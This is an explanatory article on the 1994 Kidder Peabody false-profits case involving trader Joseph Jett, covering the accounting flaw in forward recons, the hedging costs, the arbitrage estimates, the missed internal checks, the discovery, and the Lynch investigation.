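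General Electric (GE) first reported the loss in its first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (1994), a financial report that US public companies must file. It took a charge of $350 million before tax, or $210 million after tax, which came to about 12 cents a share. GE earned 62 cents a share that quarter after the charge. CNN Money (1994) and others used the pre-tax figure when they wrote of $350 million in phony profits.

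In its first filing, GE attributed $139 million of the charge to the years before 1994. General Electric's *Form 10-Q* (1994) for the second quarter raised this to $143 million after tax, or $238 million before tax. The pre-tax figure is almost the same as the SEC's figure in the table, $238.6 million of illusory profit for 1992 and 1993.

The GE and SEC totals differ over the first quarter of 1994, for which GE's figures leave $112 million and the SEC's about $100 million. The judge explained in a footnote that the SEC's enforcement staff counted even next-day exchanges as forward trades, which reduced its total from $350 million to $338 million. In January 1996, the SEC had originally alleged $348 million, which is probably GE's figure before rounding.

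None of these totals is the amount Kidder lost in the market. On the SEC's figures, removing $338.7 million from the ledger cancelled the $264 million of profit that Kidder had reported and exposed $74.7 million of losses that the exchanges had hidden. The $264 million was therefore a net figure, the false profits minus the real losses, but *Orlando Joseph Jett*, the SEC's notice of the 2007 court judgment that enforced its order, described it as the non-existent profits.

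Falkenstein gave a trading loss of $85 million and a write-down of $358 million. The loss is consistent with GE's total, since $350 million less the reported $264 million leaves $86 million. The write-down figure matches neither GE's filings nor the SEC's decisions.

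## Could any trading strategy have earned these profits?

Jett maintained that his profits were real and that Kidder's computer had only recorded them early. On 11 April 1994, six days before his dismissal, he sent Cerullo three memoranda describing a strategy with three parts:

1. Buy a set of strips.
2. Sell bond futures to protect against a rise in interest rates.
3. Enter a forward recon to turn the strips into a whole bond on a later date.

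Jett conceded that the gain on a "naked" forward recon, entered without buying the strips, would disappear by settlement. But he argued that if Kidder owned the strips, they would rise in value each day by as much as the gain on the recon shrank.

The table below tests this with the earlier example, a recon of $100 million of an 8 percent bond for settlement in 90 days. It assumes that Kidder buys all the strips on the first day and that interest rates don't change. The figures are in millions of dollars, before costs.

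| Days since entry | Gain left on the recon | Rise in value of the strips | Total with the recon | Total without the recon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 60 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 90 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Jett was right that if Kidder held the strips throughout, the $2.0 million would stay on the books, and after 90 days the strips really would be worth that much more. The recon would affect only when the profit appeared. At the SEC hearing, his side called this "Trade Date Early Recognition of Profit". Jett added that Kidder could measure its traders' profits however it liked for internal purposes, even if the method broke the rules for published accounts.

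### The cost of holding strips

The table leaves out the cost of borrowing to buy the strips and the cost of the futures. Richard Klotz, an expert witness for the SEC's enforcement staff, testified that these costs would use up nearly all the gain. Strips usually accrete by more than they cost to finance, but a trader who hedges with futures loses roughly that difference, called the carry.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that Kidder can borrow at 3 percent. Lenders in the repo market count a year as 360 days, so financing the strips costs:

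$100 million × 0.03 × 90/360 = $0.75 million

The loss on the futures comes from how the market prices them. Anyone who agrees to deliver $100 million of the bond in 90 days can buy it now with borrowed money and collect the interest in the meantime. The interest is $1.97 million and the borrowing costs $0.75 million, so the seller can accept $1.22 million less than today's price and still break even. Competition between sellers pushes the futures price down to about $98.78 million. If interest rates stay the same, the bond is still worth $100 million after 90 days and the futures price has risen to the same level, so a desk that sold at $98.78 million has lost about $1.22 million.

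| Result after 90 days | Millions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Rise in value of the strips | +1.97 |
| Financing at 3 percent | −0.75 |
| Loss on the futures | −1.22 |
| Net profit | 0.00 |

In practice the result would not be exactly zero, because futures do not follow the price of any one bond perfectly. The borrowing rate has little effect on the result. At 4 percent, financing would cost $0.25 million more, but the futures would lose $0.25 million less.

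A trader could keep the $1.22 million by not hedging, but he would then be betting on interest rates. A new 30-year bond with an 8 percent coupon loses about 11 percent of its value if its yield rises by one percentage point, so a rise of just over a tenth of a point would wipe out the quarter's gain. Jett said he did hedge, and the SEC judge found that his market exposure, as GT measured it, was nearly always within his limits.

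Klotz pointed out that Jett's memoranda showed no cost for the futures and played down the cost of financing. Jett called the testimony on hedging costs "irrelevant" because Cerullo knew he used futures and had not objected. On appeal, he argued that the SEC had no authority over futures. Neither argument is a reason to think the costs were smaller.

At a meeting on 14 April 1994, Jett conceded that the strategy's only source of profit was the carry on the strips. His own expert witness, Ernest Ten Eyck, did not think the strategy could have earned as much as Jett claimed. Jett also accepted that Kidder would have "strongly discounted" interest on the desk's holdings when it set his bonus. Even a real profit from carry would therefore have earned him a much smaller bonus than the trading profit he reported.

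In Black Enterprise's *Wall Street Rogues*, Jett dismissed the judge's ruling, saying she "didn't understand the math". But the costs also undermine his claim that Kidder was merely recognising profit early. Kidder's reports did include the total cost of financing and futures, but the SEC commissioners explained that these costs tended to come after a recon's gain, so the costs reported on any given day mostly related to older recons. If Kidder had recognised the expected costs as early as the expected income, the first day's profit would have been close to zero.

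### What the forward recon added

Jett said buying the strips "hedged" the forward recon and locked in its profit. A hedge offsets a risk that a firm already bears, but a forward recon exposed Kidder to no risk because the Federal Reserve had not agreed to anything. The commissioners concluded that the three-part strategy had only two parts.

In the example, the strips are worth $101.97 million after 90 days, whether Kidder sells them or exchanges them for the bond. Kidder also didn't have to enter the recon three months ahead to get the bond, because Jett's own brief said that strips could be converted "by a recon at any time".

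Jett compared his recons with the forward sales of strips that dealers made to municipalities in 1993. The SEC judge attributed the high profits on those sales to a small number of unsophisticated municipalities that bought at the current yield. Suppose a dealer sells $10 million of strips to one of them for delivery in four weeks, with the same interest rates as before. The price includes about $61,000 for four weeks of accretion at 8 percent, but the dealer can finance the strips until delivery for about $23,000, so he keeps about $38,000. He doesn't need futures either, because the municipality must pay the agreed price even if the market falls.

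GT also priced strips at an unchanged yield, so it gave a recon, which had no buyer, the same price that one of these municipalities might have paid. A better-informed buyer would have bargained for less. Anyone able to borrow at 3 percent could buy the $100 million of strips immediately and hold them for 90 days at a total cost of $100.75 million, so they would have no reason to pay a dealer $101.97 million for later delivery. GT's price was therefore too high even for a competitive forward sale.

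GT calculated the forward price by adding the bond's interest to the current price. In this example, that interest is more than twice the cost of financing the strip. A passage from John Hull's finance textbook, quoted in the Quantnet forum thread *forward rate question in John Hull's book*, gives the common but incorrect explanation that the difference between the two prices was the financing cost. That would be true of a competitive forward price.

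### How much arbitrage could earn

Jett also attributed his profits to arbitrage between bonds and strips. Witnesses disagreed widely about how much this could earn. The SEC commissioners reported the following estimates, as a share of the bond's face value.

| Who made the estimate | Possible profit | On $100 million of bonds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Klotz, for the SEC's enforcement staff | Rarely above 0.03% | About $31,000 |
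| Mullin, Jett's first supervisor | Up to 0.2% | $200,000 |
| Ten Eyck, for Jett | 0.3% to 1.1% | $300,000 to $1.1 million |
| Jett | 1.64% to 1.98% | $1.64 million to $1.98 million |

Jett's figures were higher partly because he used "arbitrage" in an unusual way. He told the judge that it included a "time-related element", the interest or accretion between the trade date and the settlement date. His top figure is almost the same as the 1.97 percent interest that an 8 percent bond earns in 90 days. Ordinary arbitrage can't explain why GT showed ten times as much profit when a trader moved the settlement date ten times further away.

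Independent studies support the lower estimates. In *Stripping of Treasury Securities and Segmentation in the Treasury Securities Market*, Lim and Livingston (1995) compared the prices of 40 Treasury notes and bonds with the prices of their strips on 16 days between August 1990 and May 1991. They checked whether a dealer could profit by buying either the security or its strips at the asking price and selling the other at the bid price.

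In 62 percent of the 640 comparisons, the dealer could not make a profit in either direction. In 27 percent, he could profit by buying the bond and stripping it. He could profit from a recon, the exchange from which Jett booked his gains, in only 11 percent, because strips tended to cost slightly more than the bond. About nine in ten of the possible profits were at most 0.2 percent, Mullin's upper limit, and only six of the 640 comparisons showed a profit above 0.4 percent.

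These results suggest that Klotz's figure was a little low, since nearly a quarter of the comparisons showed a profit above 0.05 percent. But Lim and Livingston used representative prices from the Wall Street Journal, and a dealer might not have been able to trade at them. Jordan, Jorgensen and Kuipers (2000), in *The relative pricing of US Treasury STRIPS*, stressed the need to reconcile such quotes with how the market sets prices. They found that profits from stripping and recons were "fleeting and rarely economically significant". Grinblatt and Longstaff (2000), in *Financial Innovation and the Role of Derivative Securities*, found little evidence that investors used the exchanges for arbitrage. Investors mainly wanted payments that the market did not otherwise offer, or a tax or accounting advantage.

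Larger price differences existed. Daves and Ehrhardt (1993), in *Liquidity, Reconstitution, and the Value of U.S. Treasury Strips*, found that on 31 May 1991 principal strips differed in price from interest strips with the same maturity by more than 1.2 percent on average, and were typically more expensive. A trader could not collect this difference through a recon, because a recon required the bond's own principal strip and he could not substitute a cheaper interest strip.

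The amount of trading needed to earn these profits depends heavily on the estimated profit margin per trade. To earn the $150.7 million that Kidder reported for the desk in 1993, a trader making 0.2 percent per trade would need about $75 billion of arbitrage in a year, or $300 million every business day. At Klotz's figure, he would need about $480 billion. At Ten Eyck's highest figure, he would need less than $14 billion, which is not obviously too much for a large dealer. But the price comparisons give no reason to expect a steady supply of opportunities that large. The judge added that traders who find a large profit at low risk will do as much of the trade as they can, which changes the prices and ends the opportunity.

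### What the desk's results showed

Even by Jett's account, the three-part strategy could explain only part of the illusory profit. He told the judge that he had used it from late 1992 to October 1993. But about $193 million of the $338.7 million arose from September 1993 onwards, during the balance-sheet reduction. The SEC commissioners noted that he did not claim to have bought and held the strips for the offsetting recons he entered in that period. Another $17 million arose in the first ten months of 1992. The strategy could therefore account for at most about $128 million.

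Kidder also did not hold enough strips to match Jett's recons. Rizzi testified that Kidder often asked the Bank of New York to lend it securities in the summer of 1993, and the commissioners inferred that Jett's actual holdings of strips were smaller than his open recons. By Jett's definition, any recon without matching strips was "naked".

If Kidder had merely recorded real profits early, they should have appeared in the desk's real results later. At the end of August 1993, Kidder's books showed about $145 million of gain from open exchanges, and all the recons behind it were due to settle by the end of the year. Yet by then the desk had lost about $55 million on real trading and interest since the start of 1992. The desk as a whole therefore never earned the profits it had reported early, though some holdings of strips may have made money from carry, with the gains hidden by losses on other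 trades.

On appeal, Jett offered a chart that he said proved he could have closed his entire position on 25 August 1993 without a profit or loss. The commissioners refused to admit it, partly because he had provided no foundation for its numbers. He said they came from Kidder's FI-10 reports, but according to the SEC judge, those reports covered only settled positions, so they would have left out the open recons and the gain that Kidder would have had to write off.

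GE's auditors found a correlation of −0.87 between Jett's real and illusory results, meaning that his real results tended to be worse when his illusory profits were larger. This is also hard to reconcile with a profitable strategy. If the recons had come with profitable holdings of strips, real profits should have grown as the recons did.

The correlation is weaker evidence about cause. Jett may have used recons to cover his losses, as the commissioners concluded, but the recons may also have added to those losses through financing and hedging costs. In the worked example, accretion offsets both costs. If the desk sold futures against a recon but never bought the strips, it would lose the $1.22 million on the futures with no accretion to offset it.

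The order of events could help separate these explanations. Losses before a burst of new recons would suggest concealment, while losses after one would suggest costs. The commissioners did not publish the monthly figures or say whether the auditors compared monthly results or running totals. The choice matters because two running totals that steadily move apart will show a strong negative correlation under either explanation.

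## Who examined the profits, and why did the flaw go unseen until March 1994?

Jett's supervisors, the repo desk, Kidder's accountants and auditors, a risk manager, the Federal Reserve and an outside accounting firm all looked at some part of his business before March 1994. Most of them were checking whether Kidder could deliver the securities, how much it would lose if interest rates moved, or whether it had filled in a form correctly, rather than whether the profits were real. In May and June 1993, David Bernstein, Cerullo's assistant, led the only inquiry before 1994 into whether a forward recon created a profit by itself. He concluded that it did not, and relied on that answer until March 1994.

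### What Jett's supervisors looked at

Mullin had a good chance of recognising the flaw because he had helped design GT. But according to his settlement with the SEC, he reviewed only summaries of Jett's profit, risk and net inventory, and did not look at trade tickets, settlement dates, counterparties or the sources of the profit. Net inventory showed little of the recons because each one added a short position in strips and a largely offsetting long position in the bond.

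The SEC judge found that Mullin also reviewed the Daily Transaction Journal, which listed every entry with its trade date and settlement date, but noticed nothing seriously irregular. He and Jett often discussed GT's screens, hedging, customers and exchanges, but never settlement dates. Mullin believed that Jett had found more customers and more arbitrage.

The judge thought Jett's profits were in line with expectations for most of Mullin's time as supervisor. That seems generous, since the target for 1992 was $1 million a month and Jett had reported $27.8 million by the end of October. According to the settlement, his profit for the year was about twice the most Kidder had ever made from strips.

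Cerullo saw profits rise much more steeply. By April 1993, the ledger showed a profit of nearly $44 million for the year, more than in all of 1992. Cerullo acknowledged at the hearing that nothing in the market explained the increase, but the SEC commissioners noted his view that such jumps were not unusual in bond trading. He read daily reports on profit, risk and the use of capital. According to the SEC's settlement with him, he did not examine trade tickets or other details of the transactions. When Jett exceeded his capital limits in the spring and summer of 1993, Cerullo raised them.

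Cerullo did ask his staff about Jett's profits. He worried that Jett might be taking too much risk, and he wanted Kidder to be able to repeat the results if Jett left. In both cases, he assumed the profits were real.

### The repo desk and its Red Books

The repo desk noticed the exchanges first because it had to find the securities for them. James Rizzi usually learned which exchanges were due from a report that reached him on the settlement date. As the volume grew in late 1992, he asked for more notice. The desk began listing upcoming exchanges in large calendar notebooks, which staff called the Red Books after their covers. The SEC commissioners dated the first one to December 1992.

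Each exchange appeared on the page for its settlement date. The entry gave the trade date, the type of exchange, the amount, the bond's coupon and maturity, and the number of strips needed, but not the profit. Some exchanges were missing from the books, but the SEC judge found that a glance was enough to see that Jett was entering recons weeks or months ahead. Besides the recons of 18, 25 and 29 weeks described earlier, the 1993 book listed $900 million of recons for 2 July alone, entered five to eight weeks ahead.

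In the spring of 1993, Rizzi took three complaints to Brian Finkelstein, who managed the repo desk:

- The volume of recons was enormous.
- Many recons did not settle, even after he had collected the strips.
- When the desk did gather the strips for a recon, Jett would often strip the same bond again a few days later.

Rizzi also wondered whether these were only paper trades, with no real customers behind them. He and Finkelstein met Bernstein, who looked into it and assured them that the trades and customers were real. Jett did have real customers, but Rizzi's suspicion was close to the truth because Jett's exchanges far outweighed his trades with them.

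Finkelstein repeatedly asked Bernstein during 1993 how Jett could be making so much money. Bernstein answered that he had investigated and was satisfied, and that Cerullo knew about Jett's trading. But Cerullo knew only that Jett had forward positions. Bernstein did not tell him until March 1994 that these positions were exchanges with the Federal Reserve.

Neither Mullin nor Cerullo knew about the Red Books. Bernstein testified that he had not known the desk was using them before 1994, but Rizzi remembered him looking through them in 1993. The judge believed Rizzi, partly because the books mattered to his work and he would have noticed someone else using them.

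### The inquiry of May and June 1993

Charles Fiumefreddo, a Kidder accountant, was identifying trades that had not yet settled so that the firm could leave them off its balance sheet. He noticed that Jett had forward positions and informed Bernstein. Jett told Bernstein that the positions were forward recons with the Federal Reserve.

Bernstein and Fiumefreddo then questioned Jett several times about how GT set the prices and whether the entries affected profit. Mike Benatar, the programmer who had designed GT with Mullin, joined some of these conversations. So did Kevin McLaughlin, a trader who worked for Jett.

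Bernstein recalled Jett telling him that the strips' total price "would equal the dollar price of the bond plus accrued interest". This was correct, but whether it revealed a profit depended on the date to which the interest ran. Bernstein testified that he thought the interest stopped at the trade date, whereas GT counted it up to the settlement date.

The table shows the difference for the earlier example, a recon of $100 million of a new 8 percent bond for settlement in 90 days.

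| | Interest to the trade date | Interest to the settlement date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of the bond | $100.00 million | $100.00 million |
| Accrued interest added | None | $1.97 million |
| Recorded price of the strips | $100.00 million | $101.97 million |
| Market value of the strips | $100.00 million | $100.00 million |
| Profit on entry | None | $1.97 million |

Under Bernstein's reading, there would still have been no profit if the bond had been halfway between coupon dates, because the strips' recorded price and market value would both have included the interest earned so far.

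The SEC judge found Bernstein's mistake surprising, because accrued interest in a bond trade always runs to the settlement date. An ordinary Treasury trade settles only a day after it is made, so someone who had never worked as a trader could have overlooked the distinction. But the judge also thought two documents, including Bernstein's own memo on the inquiry, suggested he had understood the term in the usual way. If so, he knew the correct rule but did not see that it created a profit.

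Bernstein summarised his conclusions in a one-page memo containing a few sentences and some T accounts, the diagrams in which accountants put debits on the left and credits on the right. The diagrams had no entry for profit on the trade date. Bernstein said he had shown Jett the memo and pointed out the missing entry, and that Jett had agreed the memo was accurate. Jett said he first saw it in 1995, at the federal prosecutors' office.

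The judge did not decide which of them was right. She reasoned that even if Jett had seen the memo, this would not prove he had lied about the profit. Bernstein had drawn the diagrams himself and conceded that he and Jett had not discussed them in detail. Bernstein also did not claim that Jett had ever told him outright that a forward recon had no effect on profit, although that claim would have helped explain Bernstein's mistake. He accepted that he could have found the problem in 1993 if he had asked different questions.

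According to Jett, Bernstein raised the possibility that the profits were false. Jett said he replied that he owned the strips, so their rise in value would offset the shrinking gain on the recon. He showed Bernstein an inventory report in which his positions looked flat, as evidence that he owned the strips or was buying them. The report could not prove this, because a long recon paired with a shorter stripping instruction would have looked the same. Jett said that he, Bernstein and Fiumefreddo agreed to treat the profit as "early revenue recognition".

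Jett made two other claims about the inquiry that can be compared with written evidence. He said he and Bernstein had considered entering forward strips under dummy security numbers, with a price that allowed for financing costs, but that Robert Chersi, Kidder's assistant controller, had lacked the resources to do it. An undated note on Chersi's letterhead mentions dummy numbers, but it describes them as a way to take forward trades off the balance sheet and doesn't mention profit.

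Jett also said that Bernstein and Fiumefreddo then told him to enter recons no more than 90 days ahead. Bernstein denied this, and the judge found nothing to support it except Jett's testimony. But such an instruction would explain why no recon entered in the ledger after 17 May 1993 ran for more than 95 days. Or Jett may have decided on his own to avoid conspicuous dates while people were asking questions. Fiumefreddo's testimony might have settled the matter, but neither side called him.

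The judge concluded that Bernstein had misunderstood the effect on profit, and that Jett knew this and did not correct him. She found that Jett made no false statement in these meetings.

Bernstein did not show Cerullo the memo and at most mentioned a possible distortion of profit in passing, as something unimportant. This omission was serious because, in the commissioners' view, experienced traders like Cerullo and Mullin would have seen immediately that an exchange with the Federal Reserve could not earn a profit.

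### Checks that measured something else

In May or June 1993, the Federal Reserve contacted Cerullo about Form 2004, on which primary dealers reported their government securities business. Kidder had been reporting its exchanges in the wrong category, and an internal Federal Reserve memo referred to moving them from "Customer" to "All Other". Cerullo set up a committee to deal with the problem, and Kidder hired the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand to review how it prepared these reports.

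Coopers & Lybrand reported in November 1993, and Kidder's legal department followed up with a report in January 1994. The SEC judge found that neither report dealt with the volume of exchanges or the profit on them. One planned correction would have removed unsettled positions from part of the form, making Jett's forward recons less visible to the Federal Reserve.

Jett argued that the volume of his exchanges had prompted the query, but the judge found no evidence of this. A handwritten note on a form dated 22 September does refer to "Massive Strip + Reconstitution Activity" and attributes the information to Jett. He said that a Federal Reserve official had telephoned about the figures and that he had confirmed them. No evidence showed that Kidder's managers had heard about such a call. The high figures would not necessarily have looked suspicious, since Jett was making very large next-day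 recons that month to shrink the balance sheet.

Kidder's internal auditors reviewed the zero-coupon desk in August and September 1993 and issued their final report in January 1994. They confirmed that the firm had a way to monitor the desk's profit but did not check whether the profit was correct or how Kidder valued the positions. They spoke to Jett only briefly about his strategy, as background.

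Jett told the auditors that forward transactions of one to three months made up about 30 percent of his trading, which the judge called an understatement. The auditors warned management about two risks of forward trades: the other party might be unable to pay, or its records might not match Kidder's. The second warning came close to the real problem. Kidder sent the Federal Reserve no confirmation of an exchange until the day before settlement, so until then a forward recon existed only in Kidder's own records. But the auditors worried that a trade might fail to settle and leave Kidder exposed to the market, and did not consider that the trade might not exist.

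The auditors also found that all the traders shared one password for GT and recommended giving each his own. Jett rejected this as impractical.

Barry Finer, the risk manager, monitored how much the Fixed Income Division could lose if interest rates changed. He collected summary figures from 50 to 100 ledgers every day and reported to Cerullo. Recons barely affected his measure, because the two sides of even a very large one nearly offset each other when rates moved. Finer did not look at settlement dates, because a trader is exposed to the market from the trade date onwards.

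In the second half of 1993, Cerullo told Finer to ask Jett where his profits came from. Jett named three sources of roughly equal size:

1. The gap between buying and selling prices on customer trades.
2. Arbitrage between bonds and strips.
3. Basis and yield-curve trades, which exploit price differences between related securities, such as Treasury bonds of different maturities.

Finer passed this answer on to Cerullo, and the inquiry ended there. GE's later reconstruction showed that real trading and interest lost money in those six months, so these three sources together could not have produced the profit Kidder reported.

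Claudia Sonz, another Kidder accountant, questioned Jett in December 1993, and he again attributed part of his profit to arbitrage. The SEC commissioners also quoted him answering an accountant in terms of risk, with the assurance that however interest rates moved, "we're on the right side of the spread relations". The SEC's *Administrative Proceedings and Cease and Desist Proceedings Instituted Against Orlando Joseph Jett* (1996), its announcement of the charges, alleged that Jett or a subordinate confirmed the desk's profit figure to the accountants every day. If so, this check relied on the people whose results it was supposed to test.

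During the balance-sheet reduction, the Inventory Committee, a group of senior managers including Cerullo and chief financial officer Richard O'Donnell, met weekly to monitor Kidder's assets. The committee allowed forward trades to reduce those assets, provided that the trades were legitimate and properly accounted for. It mainly tracked the size of the balance sheet, which forward entries did not increase.

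Members received packets an inch or two thick. From 17 January 1994, these included notes about multibillion-dollar "non regular way" sales of strips, which would settle later than the next business day. Cerullo testified that he had not realised the notes referred to exchanges with the Federal Reserve, and said the information was "buried" in the packets.

The jumps in reported assets in December 1993 also drew attention to Jett, and Bernstein discussed them with Cerullo that month or the next. But the judge found that the jumps revealed nothing new about the source of Jett's profits.

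### What Kidder's reports revealed

Kidder's reports contained the information needed to find the flaw, but none directly showed the profit on a forward recon. The table summarises the SEC judge's review of the main reports.

| Record | What it showed | What it left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trade tickets | Both dates, the strips' forward prices and the account number for exchanges | The resulting profit |
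| Daily Transaction Journal | Every entry, with both dates, listed by security | The profit on each exchange |
| Red Books | The amount, bond and dates of each listed exchange | Profit |
| KPPS-98, a month-end report available from September 1993 | Forward trades still open, listed by security | Profit |
| Profit and Position Report | Profit on each security | How much came from forward exchanges |
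| Fixed Income Daily Report | Total profit, positions and use of capital | Individual transactions |
| FI-12 inventory report | All positions, settled or not | Which positions came from exchanges |
| FI-10 inventory report | Settled positions | Forward exchanges |

Fiumefreddo's project produced the KPPS-98 report in May 1993. The report showed the volume of forward exchanges, but only the later version that GE's auditors used could show the profit on them.

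To work out one recon's profit from the Daily Transaction Journal, a reader had to find all its entries, which could number 62, and recognise the internal account number that marked them as parts of a recon. The reader then had to do the same for every other recon. If the exchanges averaged $200 million each, the $50 billion entered in August 1993 would have meant 250 exchanges and as many as 15,500 journal entries.

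But someone who understood GT's pricing rule could have estimated the profit from a single entry in the Red Books, which gave the amount, the coupon and both dates. Not knowing the rule was therefore a bigger obstacle than the amount of arithmetic. The judge doubted that reading the tickets, the journal or the KPPS-98 report would have exposed the problem sooner. She reasoned that Bernstein had reached the wrong conclusion in 1993 even though he already knew that Jett's forward positions were exchanges with the Federal Reserve and had asked about their effect on profit.

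The SEC commissioners thought that Mullin and Cerullo understood trading but did not follow the details of what Jett was doing, while Bernstein followed some of the details but lacked the trading experience to understand them.

Gary Lynch, the lawyer who led Kidder's internal investigation after Jett's dismissal, put more weight on attitudes. *Jack Welch's Nightmare on Wall Street* (Pare, 1994) reports that Lynch found scepticism about Jett "was often dismissed or unspoken" as his profits rose. Finkelstein's experience fits this only in part, because he spoke up repeatedly and Bernstein reassured him. Jett's lawyer called Lynch's findings "predictable, one-sided and incomplete" and complained that Lynch had not considered Jett's account (Marray, 1994, *Another head rolls at Kidder as Jett supervisor is axed*).

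### How Kidder discovered the false profits

On 8 January 1994, Jett gave a speech to Kidder's senior managers in Florida as the firm's Man of the Year. He emphasised that he had found new customers and increased Kidder's market share. His reported profits then rose even faster, and in the first quarter they came to more than half the total for 1993.

Cerullo, still worried that Jett was taking too much risk, asked Bernstein to investigate again in late February, according to the SEC judge, or around early March, according to the SEC commissioners. This time, Bernstein noticed that reported profit had risen with the volume of exchanges that Jett was cancelling and re-entering for later dates. He also found that the open exchanges were very large and doubted that Kidder could settle them.

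Bernstein took these preliminary findings to Cerullo, who said this was when he first learned of the large volume of forward exchanges with the Federal Reserve. The two men met Jett in the second week of March and eliminated some of the offsetting exchanges over his objections.

Bernstein kept working, using the original KPPS-98 report. By the end of March, he had established that GT immediately recorded a profit on a forward recon and a loss on a forward stripping instruction. He calculated that the open exchanges accounted for more than $300 million of profit. Cerullo told Michael Carpenter, Kidder's chief executive, who assigned accountants and other staff to the investigation.

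Jett's explanations changed as the questions continued:

| Date in 1994 | Whom he told | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second week of March | Cerullo and Bernstein | He moved exchanges to later dates because the arbitrage profit was still available when they came due |
| Late March | Cerullo | The back office needed time to find the strips; Bernstein had told him to roll trades forward to reduce the balance sheet; and he was recovering losses caused by that reduction |
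| 29 March | O'Donnell, Bernstein, Fiumefreddo and others | The cancelling and re-entering began with the balance-sheet reduction, and Bernstein and Fiumefreddo had approved the accounting in 1993 |
| 1 April | O'Donnell | Buying the strips hedged the recons and locked in the profit |
| 11 April | Cerullo, in three memoranda | The profits came from the strategy of strips, futures and recons |
| 14 April | O'Donnell, Cerullo and a company lawyer | He had entered recons to offset losses from the balance-sheet reduction, and Kidder should not penalise him for those losses |

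More than one of these explanations could be partly true. Jett did use exchanges to reduce the balance sheet, and the repo desk had sometimes struggled to find strips. But according to Bernstein, Jett did not connect his forward exchanges with the balance sheet at the first March meeting, although that connection later became one of his main justifications.

On 1 April, Jett told O'Donnell that at the time of the 1993 inquiry he had been entering recons two weeks ahead, to allow time to collect the strips, but the Red Book for that period listed recons up to 29 weeks ahead. O'Donnell also asked which trades hedged which, and Jett could not tell him. Jett said he had only "presumed" that Cerullo knew his approach.

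Jett correctly told O'Donnell that if Kidder cancelled the exchanges, it would not have to make a large payment to the Federal Reserve, which had never agreed to them. But his answer did not address the profit that Kidder would have to remove from its books.

Jett's most damaging statement was that he had used recons to recover losses. Nobody could plan to offset a loss this way without knowing that the entry itself would produce a gain. Cerullo testified that this explanation persuaded him Jett "knew what he was doing and why he was doing it".

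Kidder began removing the false profits before the April meetings. Jett had not carried out Cerullo's late-March order to clear the open exchanges, so Bernstein and Finer removed them, which put the loss of more than $300 million on the ledger.

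## Did Jett know the profits were false, and did Kidder approve them?

On 4 August 1994, GE published an internal investigation by Gary Lynch, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk & Wardwell and a former head of enforcement at the SEC. Lynch concluded that Jett had knowingly manipulated Kidder's trading and accounting systems to create false profits, and that nobody else had taken part. Jett maintained that his managers had known about his entries and approved them. The SEC judge and commissioners later considered far more of Jett's evidence than Lynch had, but they also decided that Jett knew how the profits arose and that Kidder did not.

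### How Lynch reached his conclusions

Kidder hired Davis Polk in mid-April 1994, just before it dismissed Jett. Federal magistrate judge Dolinger (1996) described Davis Polk's investigation in *In re Kidder Peabody Securities Litigation*, while deciding whether Kidder had to hand over its interview notes. The firm's lawyers held about 120 interviews with 65 current and former employees, and GE's auditors helped by reconstructing the trades. Lynch's report ran to 85 pages and included recommendations for better supervision. Kidder sent the SEC a draft two days before publication and asked for suggestions. The account below relies on the main findings as quoted in newspapers of the day, and on the court and SEC decisions.

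According to Marray, Lynch wrote that Kidder's failure to notice the false profits for more than two years "resulted primarily from lax oversight", along with poor judgements and missed opportunities. Pare quoted another passage, in which Lynch wrote that questions about Jett's profits "were answered incorrectly, ignored, or evaded".

Jett's lawyer, Kenneth Warner, objected in the Roanoke Times' *Kidder, Peabody* (1994) that the investigators had not interviewed his client. Jett had met with Kidder's managers in March and April to explain himself. But GE's auditors started reconstructing his trades only two days before his dismissal, so he could not have responded to their results in those meetings.

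Lynch's independence was also open to question because his firm, Davis Polk, was Kidder's trial counsel. The firm filed an arbitration claim against Jett on Kidder's behalf within days of his dismissal, more than three months before it published its findings about him. It also represented Kidder in the investigations by the SEC and federal prosecutors and in a shareholder lawsuit.

Kidder had business reasons for wanting a well-known outsider to investigate. Dolinger found that it needed to reassure customers, traders and regulators that it had not connived in the scheme, and that the investigation was crucial to this effort. On the day it announced Jett's dismissal, Kidder was already insisting that the case was isolated. Dolinger's *Memorandum & Order* adds that Kidder later used the Lynch report repeatedly in the shareholders' lawsuit, the arbitrations and the government investigations.

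Lynch denied any conflict of interest, according to *The Lone Bondsman Theory*, an unsigned web copy of an August 1994 press article. He said his firm would have pursued anyone else it had found taking part.

The conflict matters more for what Lynch said about the managers than for what he said about Jett. Kidder could admit without great risk that its supervisors had been careless, but if they had knowingly helped Jett, the firm might have faced ruinous liabilities. It therefore had a strong interest in the finding that Jett acted alone.

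The SEC's decisions are better evidence on this point, because the judge heard the main witnesses under oath and Jett's lawyers could cross-examine them. Dolinger had ruled that Kidder could not withhold what employees had told its lawyers, and Jett had notes of those interviews before the SEC hearing. But the SEC's evidence partly overlapped with Lynch's. The profit figures came from the same GE auditors, and several important witnesses were Kidder managers with their own conduct to defend.

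### The departures from Kidder

By the time Lynch's findings appeared, Kidder had lost its chief executive and the head of its Fixed Income Division. The Roanoke Times listed the changes that followed publication.

| Person | Position | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Carpenter | Chief executive | Resigned under pressure in mid-1994 |
| Edward Cerullo | Head of the Fixed Income Division | Resigned under pressure in July 1994 |
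| Melvin Mullin | Jett's first supervisor | Dismissed in August 1994 |
| David Bernstein | Cerullo's assistant | Demoted in August 1994 |
| Charles Fiumefreddo | Accountant | Demoted in August 1994 |
| Four other employees | Various | Reprimanded and reinstated |

Marray wrote that Kidder had fired Carpenter and Cerullo, while Pare described both departures as forced resignations. Jack Welch, GE's chief executive, defended Carpenter's performance but said he had to leave to reassure customers and competitors, because "perception can become reality". Kidder gave Cerullo a severance payment but reduced it to recover the pay he had earned on Jett's results.

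In September 1994, Pare argued in Fortune magazine that Kidder's problems began before Jett joined and went beyond lax supervision. Carpenter had never worked on Wall Street before GE put him in charge, and for four years he had no licence to manage a securities firm, although GE maintained that this was within the rules. He pursued rapid growth in mortgage-backed securities, using far more borrowed money than his competitors. At the end of 1993, Kidder had $93 of assets for each dollar of capital, compared with an industry average of $27. Pare calculated that, without Jett's false profits, Kidder's pre-tax earnings fell by 6 percent in 1993, while the industry's rose by 39 percent.

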